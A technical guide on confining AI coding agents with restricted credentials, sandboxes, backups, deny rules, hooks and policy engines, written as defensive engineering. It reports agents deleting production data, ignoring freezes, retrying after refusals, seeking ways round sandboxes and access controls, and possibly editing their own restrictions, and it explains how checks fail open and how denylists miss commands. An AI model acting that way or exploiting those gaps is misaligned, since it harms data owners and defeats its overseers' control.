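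Under the standard, training and warnings can't move a hazard into the "eliminated" category. For hazards in the top two grades, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. A small company can use the same scheme with much lower dollar amounts, since a loss of $50,000 might put it out of business.

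A made-up comparison shows why frequency alone is a poor guide. Suppose an agent breaks a style rule on 10 percent of 1,000 occasions a year, and each violation costs a reviewer $5 of time. The expected cost is

0.10 × 1,000 × $5 = $500 a year.

Suppose it also has 1,000 chances a year to delete production data wrongly, does so on 0.01 percent of them, and each deletion costs $200,000. That expected cost is

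0.0001 × 1,000 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year.

The engineer's afternoon is better spent on the deletion rule, even though the agent breaks the style rule a thousand times as often. The 0.01 percent would also be a guess, and it could be far too low when the agent runs into ordinary problems. Baracaldo cites a study in which agents encountered simulated errors, such as a missing file, and took dangerous actions in 64.7 percent of those runs, including attempts to get around access controls.

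For each rule, a team can ask four questions in this order:

1. How bad would one violation be, and could the team undo it? If it would cost a few minutes, leave the rule in the rule file and move on. Count a deletion as reversible only if someone has restored the data from a backup that the agent can't reach. Count a leak or a public post as irreversible.
2. Can the agent do its work without the access that makes the violation possible? If so, remove the access. This covers violations nobody thought to list, and it doesn't matter what the model believes it is doing.
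3. Could a program recognise the violation from the tool call alone? To find out, write down a forbidden call and the most similar permitted one. If a program could tell them apart, it can check each call before it runs. If the two are identical, as with `npm publish` on different days, it can't.
4. Who or what could judge the violation otherwise? It may be a program that reads more than the call, such as the contents of a file. It may be a person who knows whether today is release day, or a second model that can assess the tone of a message. Whoever judges has to do so before the harm occurs.

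The team should change the task if a violation would be severe, the agent needs the access, and nobody could judge the action in time. A person can carry out the dangerous step after the agent has prepared everything else.

### Six rules, sorted

The table applies the questions to six rules. Four of them appear in Yan's paper, some in a longer form.

| Rule | Harm, and whether the team can undo it | Can the team remove the access? | Visible in the tool call? | Where the rule belongs |
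|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run npm publish | Unfinished code becomes public, and others may copy it | Yes, by withholding the publishing token | Usually | No token, plus a deny rule |
| Never commit secrets | A password leaks; the team can replace it, but someone may use it first | Partly, by keeping secrets out of the agent's files | No | A scanner that reads the files before each commit |
| Ask before deleting production data | Customers' orders disappear; the team needs a working backup | Yes, for most tasks | Partly, as the call may not show which database it reaches | An account that can't delete, with a person handling exceptions |
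| Never log passwords or customer location | Private data spreads to more places, which may be impossible to undo | No, if the program needs the data | Rarely | A review of the code before release |
| Don't embarrass us in front of a customer | Varies, but nobody can unsend a message | Yes, if the agent only writes drafts | No | A person reads and sends each draft |
| Keep code comments short | A reviewer loses a minute | No need | No need | The rule file alone |

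Withholding the token blocks `npm publish` more reliably than the deny rule does. A project often has a release script that runs the command under another name, and a pattern matching "npm publish" won't catch it. The registry rejects any upload without a token, whatever the script is called. The deny rule is still worth adding because it stops the obvious attempt earlier.

A scanner for secrets works well on keys with a recognisable format but may miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Keeping real secrets out of the project folder covers some of what the scanner misses.

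"Ask before deleting production data" combines a prohibition with an exception, and the two need different treatment. The agent's restricted account enforces the prohibition because it lacks permission to delete. When a deletion is necessary, a person who has checked the target can run it from another account. If the agent kept permission to delete for these rare cases, the rule would always depend on the model following it.

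The logging rule is hard to enforce because the agent breaks it by writing code, but the harm comes when that code runs in production. Searching for obvious names such as `password` can help, but a reviewer has to follow where the data goes.

Whether a rule needs enforcement can change when the agent's access changes. "Don't email customers" needs no enforcement while the agent has no mail account. If someone connects one so that the agent can read support requests, the rule needs to be reassessed that day, before the agent's next session.

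## Removing the access: credentials, separate environments and backups

An agent without a working production password can't delete production data, whatever its context contains. Credentials are therefore a good place for a small team to start, and changing them requires no new software. Separate environments, sandboxes and backups come next, because an agent may still find a forgotten password or reach production by another route.

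### An account of the agent's own

People usually start an agent from their own terminal, logged in as themselves. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a personal laptop then has the user's access, including to saved logins. A team can avoid this by giving the agent its own account in every service it uses. The team can then see in each service's log which actions were the agent's, and a colleague can close the agent's account without locking anyone else out.

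The token for that account should cover only the actions and the environment that the task needs, and it should expire soon after the task ends so that an agent that finds it later can't use it. Abdelwahab says that Railway's connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. Abdelwahab adds that it offers only predefined operations, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, since an agent can still call a permitted operation at the wrong time.

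The new account does little good if the agent can still read older secrets. These may be in configuration files, command history, or environment variables, which an agent inherits from the terminal that started it. A simple remedy is to run the agent as a separate operating system user, with its own home folder and no permission to read the developer's.

Some credentials, such as the key for fetching code from GitHub, are harder to take away because the work depends on them. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment that keeps such keys in a vault outside the agent's container (an isolated space with its own files). When a program in the container contacts an outside service, a proxy adds the real key to the outgoing request, so the agent can use the key but can't read or copy it. Claude Code's cloud sessions work similarly, with a proxy that holds the user's GitHub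 token while the sandbox gets a more limited credential. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. None of these designs prevents the agent from misusing the access it still has.

The main drawback of removing access is that it interrupts work. If an agent lacks a right it needs twice a week, and a colleague takes ten minutes to sort it out each time, the team loses about 17 hours a year. Losing a database would be much worse, but the interruptions are enough to tempt people into giving the agent full access.

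### What a read-only role refuses

The earlier `report_agent` role could read a whole table and never expired. A stricter version has an end date and can't see customers' names or addresses:

```sql
CREATE ROLE report_agent LOGIN PASSWORD 'use-a-generated-one'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-31';
GRANT SELECT (id, region, total) ON customers TO report_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO report_agent;
```

These are the refusals the agent gets if it tries to remove the customers in three different ways:

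```text
shop=> DELETE FROM customers;
ERROR:  permission denied for table customers
shop=> TRUNCATE customers;
ERROR:  permission denied for table customers
shop=> DROP TABLE customers;
ERROR:  must be owner of table customers
```

`DELETE` and `TRUNCATE` can empty a table, and PostgreSQL has a separate right for each. `DROP TABLE` removes the table itself, and the right to do that comes with owning the table. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that nobody can revoke this right from an owner. Many web applications connect to the database as the owner of their tables, so an agent that uses the application's password can drop all of them, even if someone has revoked that account's right to delete rows.

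A role with fewer rights isn't always safer. If a role can delete orders but not read them, PostgreSQL rejects `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 10`, because it has to read the `id` column to apply the condition. It accepts `DELETE FROM orders`, which removes every row. Guillaume Lelarge explained this to a user in *SET LOCAL ROLE inside SECURITY INVOKER (LANGUAGE plpgsql) function* (2025), a mailing-list discussion. Tom Lane replied that the real problem was the error message, which doesn't identify the missing permission. An agent that gets this error could easily try the command again without the condition.

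PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting makes transactions read-only by default, but the agent can switch it off with one command. The grants are still needed to enforce read-only access.

A read-only role can slow the work. `SELECT * FROM customers` fails because it includes columns hidden from the role, and the agent can't correct a wrong total it finds.

### A copy to work on, and the road back to production

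Most development work can be done on a copy of the database that has the right structure and plausible contents, and that the agent can ruin without consequence. The copy should be on its own server with its own passwords. PostgreSQL roles apply to a whole server, as the blogger depesz warns. If an administrator grants the agent the built-in role `pg_read_all_data` in the database `prod-copy`, the agent gets the same right in `prod` on that server. By default, any role can also connect to any database on the server.

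If the copy starts from real records, someone should mask them before the agent gets access. For the customers table, this can take one command, run on the copy:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET name = 'Customer ' || id, email = id || '@example.com', address = NULL;
```

Free-text fields need separate treatment because a note such as "call Maria about the refund" still contains a name. Emptying them may be simplest. A small sample, such as one customer in a hundred with all of their orders, is often enough and loads faster than a full copy.

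Masking hides some bugs. If an invoice fails because the customer's name contains an apostrophe, the agent won't reproduce the failure when the name has been replaced with "Customer 4812". The masked copy also goes out of date, so someone has to refresh it.

An agent with no production password can still change production by pushing code. Many teams set their hosting service to release whatever is pushed to the main branch. If the agent can push to that branch, it can add a migration that drops a table, and the release system will run it with production credentials. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings and logs from other members, but Abdelwahab notes that those members can still trigger a release with a push.

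The remedy is to withhold the right to push to that branch, or to turn off automatic release. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a switch that pauses automatic releases without disconnecting the project from GitHub. While automatic release is off, a person has to start each release. If the agent can't change the setting, this also enforces the release part of a code freeze. Terok instead gives the agent a private copy of the repository, where it can commit and merge freely. A person checks the result before forwarding it to the real repository. Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that this review is a burden and that hidden faults are hard to spot.

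### What coding agents restrict by default

A sandbox limits the damage when an agent finds a secret or a production address in an unexpected place. It has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out private keys it had read, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Coding agents differ widely in the safety controls they provide. Mini-SWE-Agent's only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps, according to Barbaste and colleagues, while Codex has sandboxes for three operating systems. The table uses OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* to compare Codex with Claude Code.

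| | Claude Code, after the user turns the sandbox on | Codex on the user's computer, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Project folder only | Workspace and temporary folders; the `.git` folder is read-only |
| Network | Approved domains only | Off |
| If a command needs more | The agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox | The agent asks for approval |

Claude Code's sandbox leaves two openings for secrets. By default, commands inside it can read almost the whole computer. A project can close this with a few lines in its settings file:

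```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
  }
}
```

This hides the user's home folder except for the project itself. The University of Vermont explains that the sandbox doesn't govern Claude Code's built-in Read tool, so that tool also needs a deny rule. Without the `failIfUnavailable` line, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start.

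Claude Code and Codex both let users turn off approval requests, but their options remove different protections. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off nearly all the requests. It keeps any sandbox already in place, but there is none by default. Anthropic therefore tells users to run this mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, all of which also confine the built-in file tools. In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` stops the requests and keeps the sandbox, while `--yolo` removes both. For a team that wants an agent to work overnight without questions, `--ask-for-approval never` is the better choice. OpenAI's internal settings restrict its own staff to the read-only and workspace modes.

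Anthropic describes the sandbox's effect on speed as minimal. The bigger drawback is that some tools stop working. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, can't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests letting it run outside. That leaves a large gap in the sandbox's protection, because Docker can give a container access to any folder the user names. Approving a domain can also leave a gap, since an agent allowed to reach github.com to download code may also be able to upload a customer list there.

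### Backups that survive the agent

An agent with permission to change data can change it wrongly, so a team also needs a way to restore the old data. A team with no backup should set one up before any of the steps above.

A backup helps only if it survives the event that destroys the data. A snapshot on the same volume as the database can undo a mistaken `DELETE`, but it can disappear with the volume, as PocketOS's backups at first seemed to have done. Railway's *Backups* still includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Even a backup with another company isn't independent if a token on the agent's machine can be used to delete it.

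Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 1 percent chance of losing its volume in a year, and that 5 percent of restores from an independent backup fail. The chance of losing the data for good is then

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 percent.

If deleting the volume always deletes the backup, it is the full 1 percent.

To protect backups from the agent, the database server can send them to storage in a separate account, using a credential that can add files but can't delete or overwrite them. A person keeps the login that can delete backups away from the agent's machine. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which blocks deletion until a set date. The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either, because they contain the columns that its database role hides.

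Delayed deletion helps when an agent deletes a whole volume. Before Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API, at least one other customer had a volume deleted without it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS's. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. A team should therefore check that the delay applies to every route an agent could use to delete a volume. Forty-eight hours is also short, since a deletion on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening. The delay doesn't apply to rows that an agent deletes with an SQL command.

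Point-in-time restore can recover those rows. PostgreSQL records every change in a log. A team keeps one full copy of the database and archives the log from then on. To recover from a deletion at 14:05, it restores the copy and replays the log up to 14:04. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that this restores every database on the server, not a single table. If the shop has kept taking orders until 17:00, restoring over the live database would lose about three hours of orders, so it is better to restore onto a second server and copy the missing rows back.

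The newest part of the log stays on the database's own volume until the server archives it. If an agent deletes that volume, the unarchived changes are lost, and on a quiet server they could cover a long period. PostgreSQL can archive at fixed intervals, and according to its manual, a minute or so is reasonable. Archiving takes storage space, and recovery takes longer when the full copy is old.

A standby server helps when hardware fails, but it cannot replace a backup. It continuously receives the log and applies it, so it repeats the agent's deletion, often within seconds.

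Repairing damage that goes unnoticed for weeks requires older backups. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent miscalculates customers' totals and nobody notices for a month, only the monthly backups can still contain the correct totals.

### When the work needs production

Some work can't be done on a copy, such as diagnosing a query that is slow only under live load or a fault that affects a single customer's record. If the work only requires reading, the agent can connect to a standby server, which has nearly current data. A standby rejects every write, whatever the role's permissions, and a heavy query there puts much less strain on the shop. The agent will still see real customers' data, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change what is sent to the company that runs the model.

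If the agent has to change production data, a narrow tool is safer than a general password. A narrow tool performs one approved operation and holds the necessary rights itself. In the running example, the agent needs to correct customers' totals, and a database function can do exactly that:

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE FUNCTION recalculate_total(cust integer) RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp
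AS $$
  UPDATE customers
  SET total = (SELECT coalesce(sum(amount), 0)
               FROM orders WHERE customer_id = cust)
  WHERE id = cust;
$$;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION recalculate_total(integer) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION recalculate_total(integer) TO report_agent;
COMMIT;
```

The agent supplies only a customer's number. `SECURITY DEFINER` makes PostgreSQL run the function with its owner's rights, so `report_agent` can correct a total without being able to update the table directly. The owner should also have few rights. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends three precautions for such functions, and the code above includes two. The `search_path` line sets where PostgreSQL looks for the tables, so a caller can't substitute another table with the same name. The `REVOKE` line is necessary because PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function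 by default. The third precaution is to make sure no untrusted role can create objects in any of the database's schemas (the named groups that hold its tables). In older versions of PostgreSQL, every role can do this in the `public` schema until an administrator removes the right.

The agent could still run the function for every customer. If the orders are wrong, the totals will be wrong too, but someone can recalculate them, and no customer's record disappears. A developer has to write and review a function for each operation, which is worthwhile for a repair that comes up every week. For a one-off repair, the agent can write the SQL and a person can run it.

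The same approach works when a hosting company's tokens are too broad. A small program on another machine can hold the token and accept only requests to add or remove a web domain, which is what PocketOS had created its token to do. Such a tool gives no protection if it accepts too wide a range of requests. For example, a function that runs any SQL the agent sends gives the agent all of the owner's rights.

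## Checking each action before it runs: deny rules, hooks and policy engines

An agent that repairs code usually needs a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and a shell can run almost anything. Credentials and sandboxes limit what those commands can reach, but they can't allow one command and block another that needs the same access. On a laptop that has to keep its publishing token, for example, `npm test` and `npm publish` both run with the developer's rights. The harness can still treat them differently by checking each tool call against the team's rules before running or refusing it.

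### One command and its refusal

Suppose a team has decided that agents never run `npm publish`. An agent finishes a fix, and its model issues this call anyway:

```json
{ "tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": { "command": "npm publish" } }
```

"Bash" is Claude Code's tool for shell commands. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how Claude Code handles a similar call. Before running the command, Claude Code looks for checks registered for Bash calls and passes them the tool's name and arguments, in the form above with some extra fields. The check is an ordinary program that reads the command and returns a decision. If it refuses, Claude Code doesn't run the command and gives the model the reason as text.

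That text joins the context, so it influences the agent's next action as any instruction would. A message that says only "Blocked" doesn't tell the agent what to do about its unfinished task, while "Agents never publish. Leave the release ready and tell the user" gives it a permitted way to finish. An agent may still try again after a refusal, as one did behind Dhuri's gate, but the check runs on every new call.

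### A deny rule

The shortest way to set up this check in Claude Code is a deny rule in the project's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(npm publish *)"]
  }
}
```

The pattern matches the command with or without further arguments. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code matches its rules against each part of a compound command joined by separators such as `&&`, so it also finds `npm publish` in the middle of a longer line.

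There are also ask rules, which make the harness ask the user first, and allow rules, which let a call run without asking. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, it can't add an allow rule to exempt one harmless listing command. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an allow rule in another file from accidentally cancelling a prohibition.

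According to Anthropic, if the user adds a deny rule through the `/permissions` menu while Claude Code is working, the rule applies from the next tool call in the same turn. In a different harness, Yue's typed orders to stop depended on the model obeying them.

### A hook for the same prohibition

A hook does the same job with a program that the developer writes. This one is adapted from an example in Anthropic's guide that protects certain files from editing:

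```bash
#!/bin/bash
# .claude/hooks/no-publish.sh
COMMAND=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command') || exit 2

case "$COMMAND" in
  *"npm publish"*)
    echo "Agents never publish. Leave the release ready and tell the user." >&2
    exit 2 ;;
esac

exit 0
```

The third line uses `jq`, a small program for reading JSON, to extract the command from the call. If the command contains "npm publish", the script prints a reason and ends with exit code 2, which makes Claude Code block the call. With exit code 0, the hook doesn't block the call, but the normal permission rules still apply and may block it.

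The developer also has to make the script executable and register it in the settings file:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/no-publish.sh",
            "args": [],
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
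  }
}
```

For a flat ban, this is much more work than writing one line, and it has a small drawback. The script searches the whole text of the command, so it would also block a harmless search of the documentation for the words "npm publish".

A hook earns its keep when the rule has a condition. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" was one of the rules that Yan found no permission pattern could express, because the command looks the same every day. A hook can consult something besides the command. Suppose the release manager creates a file, `/srv/release/open`, on release day and deletes it afterwards. One more line above `case` is then enough:

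```bash
[ -e /srv/release/open ] && exit 0
```

The condition works only if the agent's account cannot create that file. The team would also have to remove the deny rule, which would otherwise keep blocking the command on release day. When a project has both a hook and a deny rule, either one can block a call. A hook's approval doesn't cancel a matching deny rule, and a hook that exits with code 2 blocks a call even if an allow rule covers it.

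Anthropic's hooks reference recommends the permission system for a hard allow or deny, because a hook's optional `if` field, which decides whether the hook starts at all, is what Anthropic calls best-effort. The script above doesn't use that field, so it runs on every Bash call. Anthropic's permissions page suggests a hook for checking which web addresses a command contacts, because patterns that restrict a command's arguments are fragile. A reasonable division is a deny rule for a command that agents never need, and a hook without an `if` field for a prohibition with conditions.

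Whether a hook runs also depends on where the developer saves it. Hooks in settings files also run for subagents, which are agents started by the main agent. But Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the developer's home folder, so a hook saved only there stops running when the developer moves the task from a laptop to the cloud.

### When the hook crashes

The script can fail in ordinary ways. Someone may move it, forget to make it executable, or start the agent on a computer without `jq`. What Claude Code does next depends on the exit code, as *Hooks reference* and *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a post on a personal blog, describe:

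| How the hook ends | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | It goes on to the normal permission rules |
| Exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks it and shows the model the error text |
| Any other exit code, by default | Claude Code reports a hook error and carries on |

A check "fails open" if a crash lets the action through and "fails closed" if a crash stops it. By default, a hook that crashes usually fails open. The user may see a short error notice, but nobody is there to read it during an overnight run.

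The example guards against two kinds of failure. If `jq` is missing or can't find a command in its input, `|| exit 2` turns the error into a refusal. If the script never starts, that line doesn't run, but the `onFailure` setting in the registration makes Claude Code block the call. This setting needs version 2.1.295 or later.

If a hook fails closed, a new colleague without `jq` can't get the agent to run any shell command, but they will notice within a minute and fix it. A hook that fails open can stay broken for months, because a session without a check looks just like one in which the agent never tried anything forbidden.

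A rough calculation shows why an occasional crash may still seem acceptable. If the model issues the forbidden call on one occasion in 1,000 and the hook crashes on one call in 100, the forbidden call gets through on

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one occasion in 100,000. This assumes that the two events are independent. They may not be, because a long and unusual command is more likely than a simple one to crash a script, and perhaps also more likely to be one that the team wanted to stop.

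### Policy engines

Separate hooks become hard to maintain once a company has thirty projects and several kinds of agent. A policy engine keeps the rules in one place. It is a program that receives a request, evaluates formal rules about who may do what to which resource, and returns "allow" or "deny". Companies used such engines for human users and ordinary software long before agents. Baracaldo gives XACML and OPA as examples and recommends them for protecting databases. Another is Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, in which a team could write a code freeze like this:

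```text
permit (
  principal == Agent::"build-agent",
  action == Action::"editFile",
  resource in Project::"shop"
)
when { context.codeFreeze == false };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The `when` line adds a condition, in this case that no freeze is in force. A second rule forbids agents to do anything in production:

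```text
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action,
  resource in Environment::"production"
);
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. The table shows how the rules apply to four requests from the build agent.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the shop project, no freeze | Allow | The permission matches |
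| The same edit during a freeze | Deny | The condition fails, so nothing permits it |
| Delete a file in the shop project, no freeze | Deny | No rule permits deletion |
| Edit a file in production | Deny | The prohibition matches, whatever else is permitted |

In the third row, the engine refuses by default because nobody wrote a rule about deleting files. Claude Code's ordinary mode instead usually prompts the user when a call matches no rule. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses any call that nobody has approved in advance.

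The first rule is close to what Lemkin wanted in July 2025, a freeze that holds even when the agent ignores it. It works only if someone other than the agent controls the `codeFreeze` value and the check covers every way the agent can change a file.

Making the freeze a condition on a permission also matters when the calling program doesn't send the `codeFreeze` value. Cedar then can't evaluate the permission and skips it, so nothing allows the edit and Cedar refuses it. If the team had written "forbid edits when there is a freeze", Cedar would skip the prohibition, and any general permission to edit would apply.

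A policy engine needs another program to send it each request and enforce its decision, and Baracaldo stresses that nobody should be able to bypass that program. In Claude Code, that program can be a hook that sends each call to a web address. If this kind of hook fails, the documented default is to let the call continue. A company that connects all its agents to a central engine and leaves that default unchanged loses all of the engine's checks whenever the engine is down.

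The check seldom adds enough delay to justify skipping it. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the gateway took about 19 microseconds to remove protected names from a tool's output, not counting the time to obtain the policy decision. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks both with and without the gateway's rule in force.

### What agent platforms offered in 2026

Checks of this kind have spread quickly between products. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of the same harnesses in April and July 2026. Between those dates, Codex copied Claude Code's hook event names exactly and added an importer for Claude Code's settings, and rules about behaviour moved from prompts into configuration. Codex also has its own policy rules. Shared names make it easier to move a hook between products, but a team that does so should still check what the new harness does when the hook crashes.

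Commercial products don't yet offer everything that researchers have proposed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals with five commercial agents, including Claude Code. Two of the proposals listed in Yan's summary of the survey are close to the checks described here. Progent (2025) restricts the arguments an agent may give to a tool, so a rule could permit payments only to known suppliers. AgentSpec applies conditional rules while the agent runs, much like a hook with an `if` statement. A third proposal, PAuth, limits an agent's authority to what its current task needs.

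The survey of products covers which controls exist, while Yan's own count measures how many written rules have a matching control. A company choosing an agent needs to check both which controls the agent offers and which of the company's own written rules they cover, since a long list of features is no help if none of them covers the rules that matter most.

### What a fixed check can miss

A denylist blocks the commands it lists and allows all others. Most operations can be performed by more than one command, so a denylist may block one and miss another. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined denylists in published projects for seven kinds of operation. Among the lists meant to block a given kind, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent missed at least one command for it, depending on the kind.

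Popular projects did only slightly better. Those with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but the share was at least 44.4 percent in every group of projects for every operation. It was also above 46.2 percent for each of the three agents studied.

Yan, citing a review of the field, summarizes the main result as denylists being "69.0 to 98.6% fragile". The study counted fragile lists, not the share of commands they miss or how often an agent gets past them. A list that blocks nine out of ten commands for an operation still counts as fragile, but it will probably block the most common command if an agent tries it. The figures matter more for an agent that keeps looking for another method after a refusal, as OpenAI's long-running model did with its sandbox.

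Adding entries can improve a denylist, but the developer can't tell when it is complete. An allowlist avoids this problem by listing what may run and blocking everything else. It therefore blocks commands that nobody anticipated, and the team learns about them when the agent fails to run them rather than after they have damaged a system.

The price is blocked work. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and the allowlist covers 95 percent of the calls it legitimately needs. It will then meet

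200 × 0.05 = 10

wrongful refusals per session. The agent can find another method for some of them, but others will stop the task until a person extends the list. A team can reduce this by running the agent for a week on a disposable copy, logging its commands, and approving the ones it needed. The temptation afterwards is to approve whole families of commands to get rid of the last refusals. An allow rule for a program that starts other programs approves those as well, and Anthropic advises writing out the complete inner command in such cases.

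Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands, including `cat` and `grep`, as read-only and runs them without asking in every mode, even if a team leaves them off its allowlist. The team has to deny access to secret files separately.

For the worst outcomes, a check on commands therefore works better as a second layer on top of a restricted account.

### Turning a rule file into checks

Writing checks by hand is slow, and many teams already have a file of rules written in prose, so several research systems translate prose into checks a program can enforce. ContextCov (2026) generates checks from the instruction files of coding agents, and Prose2Policy (2026) turns access rules in ordinary language into Rego, the language that OPA uses. A compiled check works better than the original sentence only if the translation is correct.

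To write the rule "Don't delete customer data without approval" in Cedar, someone has to decide whether support notes count as customer data, whether blanking a field counts as deleting, who can approve, and whether one approval covers a single command or a whole afternoon. A language model asked to do this will choose an answer to each question and produce a rule that runs without errors. The engine then applies those answers every time, even when they are wrong for an odd case that a capable agent reading the original sentence might have handled sensibly.

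Such translations often fail. In the study that checked agents' commits against their rule files, nearly three in ten of the machine-written scripts that a researcher reviewed were wrong. A faulty script used to approve or block actions would keep blocking good work or let the forbidden action through. The study's filter for bad scripts was lenient, however, so a stricter test would presumably have caught more of them.

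People make these mistakes too. Yan prepared a table of Claude Code's controls for the study of security rules and later found two errors when comparing it with the documentation. Yan had described a setting that gives the agent access to more folders as one that restricts access. Yan had also written that a list of allowed web domains blocks all others, which it does only together with another setting. Neither error changed Yan's results, but a team that relied on either setting would have had no protection where it expected some.

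AutoCedar (2026) combines generated Cedar rules with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a statement holds for every possible request. A team could ask for proof that no agent can edit anything in production. The proof would cover combinations of rules that no tester had thought to try. But it can't show that the team chose the right statement to prove, so it will still succeed if the rule and the statement use the same wrong definition of "production".

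Lee and Lee instead limit the damage from translation errors by letting a compiled rule be stricter than the agreement it comes from, but never more lenient. A translation that meets this constraint can still be wrong, but its errors cause legitimate requests to be refused, which people complain about.

A small team can get much of the benefit by writing test calls before it looks at the generated rule. For each prohibition, the team lists two or three calls that the check should refuse and the most similar calls it should allow, then runs them all. For the customer data rule, the list might include deleting a customer, deleting a made-up test customer, and blanking an address. Writing the list forces the team to decide what the prohibition means, and the team can rerun the tests whenever someone changes the rule.

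### Who writes the policy

If an agent can edit `.claude/settings.json` or the hook script, it can remove its own restrictions, perhaps while trying to fix a failing command. Lee and Lee call the general problem the "authorship hazard" and propose that an agent subject to a policy may draft changes to it, but only a person can put them into force. In their design, each approval is valid once and only for the exact text the person reviewed, so nobody can alter the draft between approval and publication.

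Their experiment shows that reviewing a policy's text is not enough. They prepared 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement for trade documents and compared the decisions before and after each edit on 344,512 requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed what someone could do or what duties applied. Six of these left the policy's text untouched and only moved a field to a different category. One moved the name of a shipment's recipient from "identities" to "public facts", so the duty to anonymise identities no longer covered that name.

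A program that compares the old and new policy and flags any loosening let all six edits through. Of the other 69, it let 33 through when its criteria were read literally and none when they were read as covering any relaxation. The researchers chose the edits themselves, and for a single agreement, so the proportions may not carry over to a coding team's policy, but the mechanism does. In the Cedar example, anyone who can move the live database from the group "production" to the group "staging", or set `codeFreeze` to false, can remove the database's protection without changing a rule.

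Lee and Lee propose sending every change of category to the stricter kind of review, with two approvers. The prototype doesn't yet include the registry of categories this requires. The reviews also take people's time, and Lee and Lee estimate that a data-sharing network would need one central approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

In Claude Code, a company's administrator can install managed settings, which Anthropic says nothing can override. Project and user settings can add hooks but can't switch off the managed ones. Permission rules from different files merge, so a reviewer who reads only the project's file can miss a broad allow rule in a developer's personal settings. The `/permissions` menu lists every rule and the file it comes from.

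A team without an administrator can keep its settings and hook scripts in the project's repository and require a colleague to review any change to them, including changes to the small files and flags that the hooks read. On the agent's machine, the team can copy the approved versions to a folder that the agent's operating system account can read but not write. Claude Code can also run a hook whenever a settings file changes during a session, and the team can use that hook to alert itself. Few people change these settings while an agent is working, so an alert is worth checking.

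## Human approval and model reviewers for rules no fixed check can express

"Don't send anything embarrassing" can't become a deny rule, because an embarrassing email and a harmless one use the same tool call. A filter could search the text for swear words, but it would still allow a cheerful payment reminder to a customer whose shop burned down last week.

"Ask before a risky change" is no easier to express as a fixed check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this command deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one project it removes only files that the next build will recreate, while in another it removes the source code and its history. A check based only on the command's text has to treat the two cases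 the same way, by blocking or allowing the command in both projects.

Somebody has to judge such actions one at a time, and that can be a person or a second model.

### Two ways to say "ask me first"

A line in a rule file such as "ask me before you push" is an instruction, so the agent decides whether to ask, as it did with Yue's "confirm before acting". An ask rule in the harness's settings works differently:

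```json
{ "permissions": { "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"] } }
```

The harness now holds every matching call until a person answers, however the model interprets the request. This is an enforced limit, but it enforces only the wait, so the harness runs the command even if the person clicks "yes" without reading it.

An ask rule also has to name a command or a tool, so a team can't write one that applies only to "risky" changes. To cover those changes, the team has to require approval for a wide range of commands, most of them harmless, and the person approving them gets a great many requests.

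### How often people say yes

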